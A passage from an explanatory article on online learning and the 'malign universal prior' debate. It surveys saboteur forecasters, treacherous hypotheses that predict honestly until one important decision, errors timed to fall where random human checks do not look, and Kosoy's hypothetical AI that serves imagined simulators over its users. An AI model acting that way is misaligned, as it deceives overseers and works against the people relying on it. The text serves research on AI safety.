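0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005

Its log loss is 5.3 nats, compared with 13.8 for following the first expert alone.

Under plain Bayesian updating, however, this protection soon disappears. If the confident expert assigns 99 per cent probability to what happens each day, the uniform expert's relative weight roughly halves daily. The mixture would lose 12.0 nats from the same error after 10 such days, and the full 13.8 after 20. Updating also shifts too much weight after the error. In the example above, the uniform expert would then hold 99.98 per cent of the weight, even if the other expert had been excellent on every other day.

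The full method therefore gives the uniform expert a constant share. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2008) describes the method as two layers. The first replaces each expert's probability p for a yes/no outcome with (1 − α)p + α/2, where α is the assumed frequency of wild forecasts. The second applies Bayes' rule to the experts using these adjusted probabilities.

With α at 1 per cent, the loss on any one forecast is at most 5.3 nats. The method adds up to 0.01 nats of loss on each ordinary day, or about 100 nats over 10,000 days. If each wild forecast would otherwise add 13.8 nats, the method reduces the total loss once the expert makes 12 of them. If the right α is unknown, the learner can put a prior on it and learn it from the data. According to Koolen and de Rooij, this adds a loss of about half the logarithm of the number of rounds plus a constant, which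 together come to at most about 5.3 nats over 10,000 days with two experts.

The method limits the log loss but doesn't necessarily correct the decision. If the overconfident forecaster puts the chance of a flood at one in a million, softening raises it to 0.5 per cent, still far below the 10 per cent needed to sound the sirens. An α of 20 per cent would raise every forecast to at least 10 per cent, so the sirens would sound every day.

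### Experts that come and go

An expert may also be unreliable for weeks rather than a single day. Koolen and de Rooij describe the fixed-share algorithm of Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth for cases where the best expert changes. After each Bayesian update, the learner takes a fraction α of every expert's weight and redistributes the total among all the experts. This is Bayes' rule when α = 0, and the weights never change when α = 1.

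In the earlier example of three switches among 1,000 forecasters over 10,000 days, the extra log loss relative to the best schedule is at most about 55 nats if the service sets α to the true switching rate. If it sets α to 1 per cent, the bound rises to 142 nats.

Koolen and de Rooij avoid tuning this rate by using the switch distribution, which makes switches less likely over time and allows for them to stop eventually. The bound for the same schedule is about 67 nats. If the last switch comes by day 300, the bound is about 53 nats, however long the service continues afterwards.

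Fixed share can also help a saboteur recover, because a learner that adapts quickly to change must let discredited forecasters regain weight quickly. With 1,000 forecasters and an α of 0.1 per cent, no forecaster's weight falls below one in a million. If a forecaster at that minimum then gives 90 per cent probability to what happens each day, while the others give 10 per cent, it regains most of the weight in seven days. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster that gave zero probability to something that happened would never recover.

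Some experts make no forecast on most days. A snowmelt model, for instance, might issue forecasts only in spring. Yoav Freund, Robert Schapire, Yoram Singer and Warmuth introduced a method in 1997 for such "specialists", now also called sleeping experts. The learner averages the forecasts of only the experts that are awake, meaning those that make a forecast that day, and leaves the weights of the others unchanged.

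For log loss, the bound comes from treating each sleeping expert as if it had made the learner's own forecast, the same method that protects an open-minded Bayesian from late hypotheses. The learner and the expert then have equal losses on the days the expert sleeps, so those losses cancel. Over the days the expert is awake, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most the usual ln(1/w), even if there are only ten such days a year.

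A saboteur can sleep through difficult days without losing weight, though it can't gain weight by sleeping. A saboteur that is always awake must forecast well to keep its weight, so the option to sleep makes it easier to wait for one decisive moment.

### Bayesian agents that trust a bad expert

In all these games, the learner checks the experts against an outcome. A learner that takes an expert's data as evidence about the world has less protection. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a random reward. The agent considers 500 possible worlds, which differ in their rewards for each action. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a world from the posterior and takes the best action in that world.

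The agent also sees an expert's rewards, but not the actions that produced them. It assumes that the expert always takes the best action, and rules out worlds in which the best action would rarely give such rewards. When this assumption was true and the worlds differed enough, the expert's data helped greatly. Agents given 2,000 samples from the expert had almost no regret from the start when choosing among 50 actions.

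The researchers then corrupted these samples in two ways. A "mistaken" expert sometimes chose at random among the other actions. At worst, its data didn't help the agent, and when enough samples were good, the agent still learned, but more slowly. An "adversarial" expert mixed good samples with rewards typical of the best action in a different world, chosen so that an agent who believed in that world would take the worst possible action in the real one. When most of the data were adversarial, the agent did worse than it would have with no expert data.

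The cause is misspecification, since none of the 500 hypotheses includes a lying expert. The posterior therefore concentrates on the world whose best action would produce rewards most like the observed mixture. Above a certain share of false data, this is the adversary's world, and the agent becomes, in the researchers' words, "confidently wrong". It may choose badly even when it predicts the expert's rewards as well as any of its hypotheses can.

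Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose that the agent also estimate how often the expert takes each action. In each round, it can then learn either from its own result or from the expert's, depending on which it expects to reveal more about the best action. They tested this on problems with 20 actions, using an expert that chose at random half the time. In worlds where a good expert's data would have been very useful, the agent that trusted the expert had high regret throughout, while the agent that modelled the expert learned to rely on its own results.

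This defence assumes that the expert's behaviour never changes and that every reward it shows comes from a real action. A deceiver violates the first assumption, and the adversarial expert in the earlier experiment violates the second.

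## The argument that the universal prior is malign

The games in the last section included a saboteur by design. Christiano argues that the universal prior contains saboteurs without anyone putting them there, and that they may hold most of the weight when an important decision comes. The prior gives a program of L bits a weight of about 2^−L, regardless of how long the program takes to run. A program 10 bits shorter than another therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight, and this ratio stays the same as long as the two make the same predictions. In the earlier flood example, a saboteur needed more than five times the honest forecaster's weight to silence the sirens, which is an advantage of only 2.3 bits.

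The debate has mostly happened in online posts and comments, not in journals. Abram Demski's *Malign Prior Arguments*, last updated in February 2026, is an index of these posts, and the opinions in them vary widely. Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but says this is not a big deal, while nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, says the argument never made sense.

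### How a short program could contain a saboteur

In 2020, Mark Xu restated Christiano's 2016 argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. It has six steps:

1. Someone feeds a long record of data, such as the output of a camera, into a learner that uses the universal prior, and bases an important decision on its predictions.
2. The prior covers every program, including short ones that compute whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules, shows how much can come from simple laws. In some of these universes, intelligent life probably evolves and spreads.
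3. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple, and conclude that their universe has a substantial weight in the universal prior.
4. A program must also specify which part of its universe to read as output, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. The inhabitants work out which reading rules are simplest and take control of the places those rules read.
5. Some of them want to influence other universes. They use these places to output accurate predictions of the data that decision-makers elsewhere are feeding into the prior.
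6. When a decision they care about arrives, they output a false prediction that serves their aims.

The program contains only the physics, the starting conditions and the reading rule. The inhabitants think of the plan themselves, so it adds nothing to the program's length. Xu uses this to answer the objection that a predictor that turns malign must be longer than one that never does.

If another universe has simpler laws than ours, the shortest description of our data may be a program that runs that universe and lets its inhabitants describe ours. Xu compares this to a programming language in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put ordinary code in quotation marks and add a command that runs it.

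Some objections to this story lower the attackers' weight by only a few bits. If just one civilisation in 1,000 attempts the plan, their combined weight falls by 10 bits. A civilisation that finds the plan too resource-intensive can pursue it with a probability of 1 per cent, which lowers its weight by 7 bits and the resources it expects to use by a factor of 100. Civilisations with opposing aims might cancel each other out, but Xu suggests that 100 of them could make this rare by each interfering with a probability of 1 per cent.

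### How many bits a civilisation needs

Xu estimated the length of such a program. The rules of the Game of Life take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu guesses that a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 block, which takes 8 bytes, could give rise to intelligent life, and that the reading rule takes 2 more. The total is 16 bytes in the shortest language, and Xu's full range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. By comparison, Xu estimates that the data the learner has received by the time of an important decision contains a megabyte or more of information.

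These figures make it plausible that the learner's hypotheses include such programs, but not that these programs get most of the posterior weight. Nobody knows whether any 8-by-8 pattern in the Game of Life leads to intelligence, and 16 bytes is already 128 bits. The malign program's weight relative to the alternatives depends on the difference in length between it and the shortest benign program that predicts the same data.

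The attackers can gain some bits by choosing their targets, which Christiano calls the anthropic update. They only need to predict the streams of data that somebody feeds into the universal prior before an important decision. They can also ignore anyone who uses a version of the prior that gives their universe little weight. The version depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs, and Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable language. If one decision in 1,000 is important, the two restrictions together gain the attackers 30 to 40 bits over a hypothesis that spreads its predictions across all cases. An honest program could make the same update, but its code would have to define an important decision.

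### Wei Dai's accounting

A later version of the argument compares the lengths term by term. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the learner's universe Predictoria and the attackers' universe Adversaria, and quotes an accounting by the cryptographer Wei Dai. With K again standing for the length of the shortest program, the honest hypothesis has length

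K(physics) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions, given the physics) + K(pointer to the learner's planet)

and the hypothesis that the learner is in a simulation has length

K(physics) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions, given the physics) + K(pointer to the simulation)

Dai assumes for simplicity that both universes have the same physics, so the first terms are equal. The starting conditions may be about equally complex too. Adversaria's computers and its plans to interfere add no complexity, because they develop from its physics and starting conditions. The comparison therefore depends on the two pointers.

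Dai supposes that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each with roughly the same weight as the original. Together the simulations would have a trillion times the weight of the real planet, an advantage of 40 bits. Wyeth objects that selecting one of a trillion similar simulations takes about 40 bits, which cancels the gain. The simulation hypothesis then gets more weight only if it is easier to specify some simulation in Adversaria than the real planet in Predictoria.

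Wyeth adds that a complete simulation hypothesis must also specify when Adversaria interferes. Fewer than 2^(k+1) moments have a description of at most k bits, so moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, and Predictoria should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind. However, the description length grows very slowly, so fear of interference could affect decisions for many years, particularly around important moments. Dai also notes that Adversaria can stop each simulation after interfering and start a new one from Predictoria's current state, so it never runs out of simulations that match the data so far.

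### Why the attackers' pointer may be shorter

The part of a hypothesis that links its physics to the learner's data is called a bridge rule. A benign program that computes our whole universe needs a long bridge rule, because it must pick out one planet, one camera on it, and the way that camera turns light into bits. The universal prior does not favor this source of data over the inside of a star or a cloud of dust.

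The attackers can choose whichever reading rule is simplest and send the camera's data through it. Because they are interested only in decision-makers, they leave out stars, dust clouds and lifeless planets, so the program needs no extra bits to exclude them. Christiano illustrated this in the comments on *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a 2021 post by Michael Cohen, who co-wrote *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Suppose that one reading rule in 2^1000 reads a particular camera, and one in 2^600 reads the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could control. The attackers would then have an advantage of 400 bits. Christiano invented the numbers, but he is confident that the attackers have the advantage.

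Cohen replied that the inhabitants can't know which rule is used to read output from their universe, because nothing they observe depends on it. In one example, a small machine has 80 output instructions with three options each, so there are 3^80 possibilities, or 127 bits of uncertainty. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally likely machine that writes a 0 in the same situation.

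Christiano answered that the inhabitants don't need to know the rule. They can write their message in many places and many codes. Wherever they guess wrong, the output doesn't match the learner's data, which rules out that version of the program. The uncertainty about 0 and 1 adds one bit to the honest program too. Only a tiny fraction of reading rules would read something the inhabitants can control, but Christiano thinks an even smaller fraction would read an ordinary camera built by people who knew nothing about the rules.

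### The dispute over which program is shorter

Cohen expects honest programs to be shorter than treacherous ones. To predict well, a treacherous program has to compute the truth, and it also has to determine when to depart from it. The part that computes the truth is itself an honest program, and it should be shorter than the whole.

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post about Cohen's paper, Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole program. For example, a short program might generate a long one and then run it. If a program simulates a civilisation, the inhabitants work out how to predict the data, so the code doesn't have to contain their methods, while an honest program's code may have to.

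Christiano also argued that if the models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the honest one needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one, a difference of one part in ten billion. The treacherous model would then have about 10^30 times the weight of the honest one. There would also be around 2^100 treacherous models no longer than the honest one, since one can add any 100 bits of padding to the shorter model. The ratio of weights matters for learners that can ask for help, because the number of queries they need may grow in proportion to it.

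Cohen made the most detailed attempt to quantify the disagreement. The honest program in this comparison finds important decisions directly and predicts their data, without involving a civilisation. Cohen called the figures point estimates and gave wide ranges for them.

| Part of the program | Cohen's estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet started its output when they act | 18 | 10–30 |
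| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to predict the data behind important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Malign program, total** | **96, later 81** | |
| **Honest program** | **30** | **18–100** |

On these estimates, the honest program has an advantage of 66 bits, or 51 after Cohen's revision, and the malign program is negligible. Christiano objected to the first three rows, arguing that a program could search many universes for a beacon, a signal that a civilisation would build for such a search to find, rather than depend on a civilisation guessing how its output works. Christiano thought this search would be simpler to specify than a search for important decisions. Cohen agreed that it would save many bits, but guessed that the two searches differ in length by no more than about 8 to 15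 bits.

The remaining disagreement is over 15 bits, enough to decide which program is shorter. Suppose the beacon search is 8 to 15 bits shorter than the honest program. The last two parts of the malign program add 20 bits, so the honest program is still shorter overall, by 5 to 12 bits. But Christiano had also argued that the beacon search largely removes the 15 bits for deciding to predict, because only civilisations that want to influence the prior build beacons. The malign program would then be shorter by 3 to 10 bits, enough to silence the sirens. The estimate for deciding to predict itself ranges from 8 to 35 bits.

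Christiano also found Cohen's last two estimates surprisingly high. Together they imply that only about one civilisation in a million tries to manipulate the prior, which Christiano called low but not totally indefensible.

### What enough data can do

In a review of Xu's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that the argument seems to conflict with Solomonoff's convergence bound. With enough data, no program can keep predicting better than the mixture in any computable world. A civilisation loses weight in the mixture whenever its distorted predictions turn out wrong, so it can't have lasting influence, even if it cares about only a few worlds. Giving the learner enough data before asking it anything should therefore remove the problem, although nobody can compute how much is enough.

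A malign hypothesis with a large initial advantage could still do considerable harm before it loses its influence. Suppose it starts 100 bits ahead of an honest one and copies its forecasts, except that it gives each flood a 1 per cent chance when the honest one gives 60 per cent. Each flood then reduces its lead by 5.9 bits, so it would keep the sirens silent for 17 floods. The convergence bound would still hold, because the honest hypothesis's low prior weight makes the bound large.

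Wentworth then described an exception to the guarantee. The universal prior is not computable, so the theorem does not cover a world whose future depends on the learner's own output. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studied a similar difference between predicting and acting. If the learner only predicts, changing the programming language that defines the prior changes the number of errors by at most a constant. If it acts, a bad prior can mislead it indefinitely. For instance, the prior may give most of its weight to the hypothesis that any departure from a certain routine leads to permanent ruin. The agent then follows the routine and never collects the data that would refute the hypothesis.

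Wentworth concluded that malign hypotheses are dangerous only where Solomonoff's theory already fails for other reasons, and that a good theory of learners embedded in their world would probably make the problem go away.

Christiano replied that an attack needs only important decisions on which the learner gets no feedback, and malign agents that can recognise those decisions. These agents can predict honestly everywhere else, so the hypotheses that contain them never lose weight. Christiano did not see how a better theory of embedded learners would prevent this. But he agreed that a malign prior does not matter if the learner gets feedback on every important decision and has time to recover from a catastrophe.

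Christiano also conceded that the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. He argued that it arises when a learner is much weaker than the agents inside its own hypotheses, and that a learner that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is wasting its computing power. Vanessa Kosoy disagreed with this last point, because the learner could reason about what those agents would do without running them, and this reasoning might take little computation.

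A computable version of the prior has similar problems. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader proposed limiting the length and running time of the programs. This keeps a bound on error relative to every efficient predictor. Another reader replied that malign programs also stay well within this bound. They predict well on average and can choose when to err.

### Wyeth's obstacles

Wyeth used to think that reasoning with the universal prior is correct and that there is no attack. On that view, if the prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners may interfere, people should take that possibility seriously too. Conversations with Demski, Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant and especially Sam Eisenstat changed Wyeth's mind. People know that whatever makes predictions about our universe is part of it, but the universal prior does not include this knowledge. Under the prior, data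 from a sensor attached to a computer is a coincidence that needs explaining, and a hypothesis about simulators explains it.

Wyeth compares this to an argument for intelligent design. The argument is that you were unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes an interest in you, and you had better do what it wants. Most people would not accept this argument, but a learner that finds its own existence surprising might.

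Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work, because several things must all be true of Adversaria:

- Its laws and starting conditions are simple.
- Intelligent life evolves there without the program specifying it.
- This happens fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits, as Demski noticed.
- The inhabitants care a great deal about influencing other universes.
- They have enough computing power to run many simulations.
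- They can coordinate with rival civilisations that are attempting the same thing, although each may find it hard to reason about the others.

Predictoria must also be computable, and preferably simple, since otherwise Adversaria would have to run far more simulations to include it. Its learner must be able to reason about Adversaria, which is probably hard.

An obstacle that stops 999 out of 1,000 civilisations reduces the attackers' advantage by about 10 bits, so even six such obstacles would not outweigh an advantage of 100 bits. But some obstacles could be absolute. For example, if Predictoria isn't computable, no program can simulate it exactly. Overall, Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, because the simulation hypothesis has no large advantage at the start and loses weight over time.

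### The argument without the universal prior

No computer can run the universal prior, but Matolcsi (2024) disagrees with the response that this makes the problem purely academic. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi argues that the part about Solomonoff induction is "not particularly load-bearing" and that a more general argument can replace it.

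Kosoy reached a similar conclusion in a review of Xu's post, writing that the attack threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, can reason about which civilisations exist in other universes, and has "cartesian" hypotheses, meaning ones that directly predict the AI's own observations and actions.

Kosoy illustrates this with a story about a highly intelligent being that wakes up in a circle of wizards, who have summoned it to save their world. It soon understands that world's laws. The hypothesis that it lives in a simulation doesn't explain those laws any better, but it does explain why it is the Holy One, as the wizards call it, and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. Simulators would focus on the Holy One because its decisions matter most. It therefore concludes that it is in a simulation and sets out to serve the simulators instead of the wizards.

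One reader doubted that people think this way, since few would harm their family because of an abstract argument about other universes. The reader suggested designing an AI that does nothing when its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that an AI that pauses at every small conflict will always be paused. If it tolerates small conflicts, the malign hypotheses will dominate, because they explain the AI's observations astronomically better.

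Kosoy once argued that if malign hypotheses had very large weight, we would probably be living in a malign simulation and would have bigger problems than AI. She later withdrew this argument. A simulation hypothesis can gain all its weight by shortening the bridge rule, which is an artefact of describing the world from one AI's point of view, so the hypothesis need not explain anything about the physical world.

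### Attempts to repair the prior

Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* examines several repairs and finds a problem with each. The first is to build a learner that knows it is a learner inside a universe and makes the anthropic update itself, so that the attackers are no longer the only ones making it. But alien civilisations could build many copies of the learner, give them the same data as the original up to the important moment, and then show them whatever continuation suits the aliens. If most learners that have seen this data are copies, the original should expect the aliens' continuation too.

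Teaching the learner to rule out simulations would not help, because the aliens could use real planets, which Taylor calls zoos. These would resemble planets where life evolves naturally, but hidden nanobots would influence events at the right time.

The learner could instead give more weight to copies of itself whose decisions affect more of the universe. A natural Earth has more influence than one of many zoos, so the real learner would count for more. But this requires knowing in advance which parts of the universe are important. If the learner wrongly counts a region as important, aliens could exploit the mistake by giving their zoos control over that region. Taylor is pessimistic about this approach and reports that Christiano was too.

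A commenter on Taylor's post observed that a learner with the right goals would do this weighting automatically, because it would focus on the case where its actions matter most. But an AI that learns its goals by predicting a human teacher has to make those predictions first, and the attackers can distort them. The same commenter proposed letting hypotheses refer to the learner's own source code without adding much to their length. The honest hypothesis could then find the learner by searching the universe for where this code is running, which would shorten its bridge rule considerably.

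A speed prior penalises a program's running time as well as its length. Jürgen Schmidhuber published the idea in 2002, and *Learning Universal Predictors* lists it among the approximations to Solomonoff induction. In the form Xu describes, the penalty is the logarithm of the running time, so a program that takes 10^60 steps has about the same weight as an instant one that is 199 bits longer. This penalises universes in which a civilisation must evolve, master physics and simulate others before it outputs anything useful. It also penalises an exact simulation of our own universe, so the honest hypothesis would have to be a fast approximation.

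Taylor doubts that the penalty is enough, because a malign hypothesis could contain a short, fast program that reasons about the probability that Earth is in a zoo, instead of computing the aliens' universe. A commenter asked how such a program could know what the aliens would output without simulating them. Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that fast programs can still be malign. A fast program might search for a second program and run it, and requiring the second program to be fast too could make the search take longer. The fastest combination may therefore leave the second program extra time for scheming.

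Another option in Xu's post is to randomise the prior by letting precise details of history determine which programming language defines it. Attackers who can't reproduce this history don't know which prior to target, so they lose the 20 to 30 bits they would gain from knowing. The method fails if some civilisations can simulate history precisely, or if civilisations that each do well under different priors can cooperate.

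Kosoy proposed a prior with separate parts for physics and the bridge rule. The physics comes from the universal prior. The bridge rule is a random finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states, and the prior makes large automata common. A long bridge rule therefore lowers a hypothesis's prior probability only slightly, so a simulation hypothesis gains little from having a shorter one.

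Christiano had considered something similar, but saw a loophole. The physics could be a giant universe that runs every possible computation, and the bridge rule, which needs little computation, could then select the useful one. Kosoy calculated that this selection would take many bits. Selecting an n-bit program requires a particular automaton with about n states, and the chance of finding it inside a random automaton with m states is roughly m^−n. For a 100-bit program and 1,000 states, the selection takes about 1,000 bits instead of 100.

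Christiano remained wary of any attempt to write down the right prior, because attackers might exploit a single overlooked flaw. He preferred to make the learner good enough at reasoning to notice everything the attackers notice. For example, if agents inside a hypothesis realise that some decisions matter more than others, the learner should realise it too. Kosoy was more optimistic, arguing that attackers who evolved in a universe favoured by some bias would tend to share that bias, and so would target universes like their own rather than ours.

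**Removing the bridge rule.** Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, the subject of AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), builds on the infra-Bayesian hypotheses described earlier. Its hypotheses describe the physical world from no particular point of view, so they need no bridge rule.

Kosoy says this removes the astronomical advantage of malign hypotheses but does not eliminate them. A learner could then protect itself by acting only when all hypotheses with a reasonable weight agree. Christiano doubted this would be enough. Even a learner that considers every hypothesis with more than a billionth of the weight will miss the honest one if it is more than about 30 bits behind, and the attackers would still benefit from concentrating on important decisions. Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one does not. She suspects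 that two such learners in the same universe would come to agree, which would let an AI and its user reach the same beliefs, but she has neither proved nor precisely stated the theorem.

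## Well-timed errors, missing feedback and irreversible actions

The dispute over the universal prior is about how much weight malign hypotheses have compared with the honest one. If the honest hypothesis is in the prior, the regret bound and the Bayesian theorem both apply. They limit total error, but a malign hypothesis may need only one well-timed error to do harm.

### A hundred mistakes in a billion forecasts

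In the simplest case, every hypothesis says only yes or no, and one of them is always right. The learner takes a weighted vote and drops every hypothesis that errs. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the surviving weight was on the wrong side, so after m mistakes at most 2^−m of the original weight is left. The true hypothesis keeps its weight w throughout, so

number of mistakes ≤ log₂(1/w)

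If w is 2^−100, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* gives the corresponding limit for the universal prior as one error per bit of the shortest program that produces the data. Over a billion forecasts, or one a second for about 32 years, 100 mistakes average one per ten million forecasts.

An adversary can choose all 100 dates, and may choose the days that matter most. Suppose the first saboteur has half of the prior weight, the second a quarter, and so on down to the hundredth, which has 2^−100, the same as the true hypothesis. Each saboteur makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis until its own date, then predicts the opposite. On the first date, the first saboteur has half of the weight, so the vote is tied, and in the worst case the tie goes to the saboteur. The learner then drops it, which leaves the second saboteur with half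 of the remaining weight. The same thing happens on each of the remaining dates.

A Bayesian mixture of these hypotheses gives the true outcome a probability of 50 per cent on each of the 100 dates. Its total log loss is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3 nats, exactly the regret bound. Its total squared Hellinger distance from the truth is 58.6, within the Bayesian limit of 69.3. Both theorems hold, but neither rules out any of the 100 errors. The bound on mistakes guarantees no errors only if the true hypothesis starts with more than half of the prior.

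A cautious threshold reduces the possible number of missed floods but allows more false alarms. If the sirens sound whenever the forecast reaches 10 per cent, a flood is missed only when hypotheses holding more than 90 per cent of the surviving weight are wrong. By the same argument, there can be at most 30 missed floods, but up to 657 false alarms.

### Following a single hypothesis

MAP prediction can do far worse, because its error bounds grow like 1/w. In *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, Poland and Hutter proved a bound of this order on its total expected squared error and gave an example that reaches it up to a constant factor.

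A version of their example has a river that never floods and 1,000 hypotheses with almost equal prior weights. One hypothesis predicts that the river will never flood, and each of the others predicts daily floods starting on a different day, from day 1 to day 999. If the prior slightly favours the earlier dates, a MAP learner follows the day-1 hypothesis on day 1, the day-2 hypothesis on day 2, and so on, raising 999 false alarms in a row. A weighted vote errs at most once, when only two hypotheses are left, because until then most of the remaining hypotheses predict a dry day.

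With a prior weight of 2^−100, 1/w is about 10^30, so the MAP limit would allow a mistake on every one of the billion forecasts. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* shows that this limit cannot be improved in general, even when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias. But the coin case is less alarming, because the daily error shrinks quickly and the total grows large only through small errors that continue for an extremely long time.

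The comparison matters in practice because most applications use one model at a time. Poland and Hutter point out that training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting is roughly a search for the MAP hypothesis. Demski warns in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that even a very good simplicity prior only gives reason to expect that one of the shortest hypotheses that fit the data is right, not necessarily the shortest.

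### Trusting a prior for prediction and for planning

Demski mainly argues that a prior can be nearly ideal for prediction and still be unsafe for planning. Rare errors do little harm if they fall at random, but they can be catastrophic if something selects when they occur. Suppose that 1,000 of the billion forecasts matter and that 100 forecasts are wrong. If the errors fall at random, the chance that at least one hits an important forecast is about one in 10,000, but a saboteur could place all 100 on important forecasts.

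The exchange about time-limited programs in the comments on Wyeth's post centered on this point. If every program within the limits has equal prior weight, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of any efficient predictor by at most the predictor's length in bits. One reader objected that malign programs fall well within this bound, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for an explanation of how error bounds could rule them out.

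The other reader answered that the bound covers the total error over all data. It does, but that total can still be large. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long, the learner may lose up to 1,000 bits more than that program. In the earlier example, the learner loses an extra 5.9 bits for each flood to which it gave a 1 per cent chance instead of 60 per cent, so the bound allows 169 such floods.

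Demski suggests giving important cases more weight when measuring accuracy. But somebody has to specify which cases are important, and Garrabrant and Demski point out in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that telling the system this also tells a malign hypothesis when to err. The designers instead hope that good behaviour in unimportant cases carries over to important ones, and that the system can't distinguish the two.

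### Why no test is long enough

Waiting for an adversarial hypothesis to make an error does not work either. The MIRI post considers programs that should output 1 forever, where a single 0 is a catastrophe. It assumes that nobody can understand the code, so the only test is to watch the output. Among programs of length L that eventually output a 0, the longest wait for the first 0 is BB(L), a form of the busy beaver function. An observer can be certain that a program of length L is safe only after seeing BB(L) ones.

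BB(L) grows faster than any computable function. If an upper limit on it could be computed, a computer could run each program of length L up to that limit and find out whether it would ever output a 0. Deciding this is a version of the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. The average over all programs of length L also outgrows every computable function, because it is at least BB(L) divided by the number of programs, which grows only exponentially.

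Even very short programs can wait a very long time. The number 9^(9^9) takes a few characters to write but has about 370 million digits. A program that outputs its first 0 at that step would pass any test anyone could carry out.

Limiting the running time doesn't remove the problem. In Demski's example, a program must finish a long calculation before it can do harm, such as recovering a password from its cryptographic hash. If the program controls traffic and has to stay online for years, it can do a little of the calculation at each step and still produce every output quickly.

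### Errors that nobody sees

A hypothesis loses weight for a mistake only if the learner finds out about it. In *Handling adversarial errors*, an Arbital essay on AI control, Christiano considers a system in which people check a random 1 per cent of decisions. They catch one in 100 bad decisions on average, so a learner with a limit of 100 mistakes could make about 10,000 bad decisions. If the system learns for a month and its developers then release a version that no longer learns, the limit gives no protection after release, because the system can repeat the same mistake forever.

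Random checks can also miss the one place where the error is. In Christiano's example, a trainer asks a system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, the trainer asks the same question about each half of the range and sees whether the three answers are consistent. The trainer then picks one half at random and repeats the procedure until only one number is left, which is easy to check by hand. If the system wrongly believes that 1 is prime and is right about every other number, all its answers are consistent, but its answer to the original question is wrong. The trainer has a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the number 1, so it takes 8,000 wrong answers on average to discover this one false belief.

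The checks also have to be unpredictable. Otherwise, a malign hypothesis can keep its weight by making errors only where nobody checks. Christiano doubts that a better understanding of learning will let designers control when errors occur, and prefers to build systems that can survive a small number of errors at the worst possible times.

### Traps

An agent cannot recover from its first error if that error is irreversible. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with two possible worlds. In one, choosing A in the first round leads to heaven, where the agent gets the maximum reward forever, and choosing B leads to hell, where it gets the minimum. In the other, A leads to hell and B leads to heaven.

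The agent must choose before it has any data. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and it chooses A with probability q, its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − q)T in the first world and qT in the second. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no algorithm can guarantee low regret in both worlds. An action with irreversible consequences is called a trap. Matolcsi notes that the real world is full of traps, most notably death, and that neither classical learning theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of what an agent should do about them.

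Most regret theorems assume there are no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't recover from. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) observe that most algorithms with regret guarantees rely on this assumption and essentially try everything. They instead let the agent consult a mentor, but a mentor may not be available.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that has no mentor but can choose not to act. In each round, it sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing routine. The routine earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. It works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that situation. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what the routine would have earned.

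Liaw and Plaut proved that acting without looking at the situation, even just in the first round, can make the expected regret infinite. This happens when very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite. But caution can't always keep expected regret low. Suppose that L is 1 and that, over 10,000 rounds, every situation is at a distance of 10,000. The routine might earn 1 every time or lose 9,999 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. Its expected regret is 5,000 if it never acts and at least about 5,000 if it acts even once.

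Their algorithm works between these extremes. It abstains in all situations beyond a certain distance, which is set larger if the agent will operate for longer. It divides the situations within that distance into small cells and stops acting in a cell once the results there show that the routine does harm. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's average expected regret goes to zero.

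### A threat that is never tested

An agent that avoids traps can also fall victim to a false warning, like the threat of permanent ruin in Leike and Hutter's example. The agent in their example is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which uses the universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. They build the threat into what they call the dogmatic prior:

1. Choose any computable routine, however foolish.
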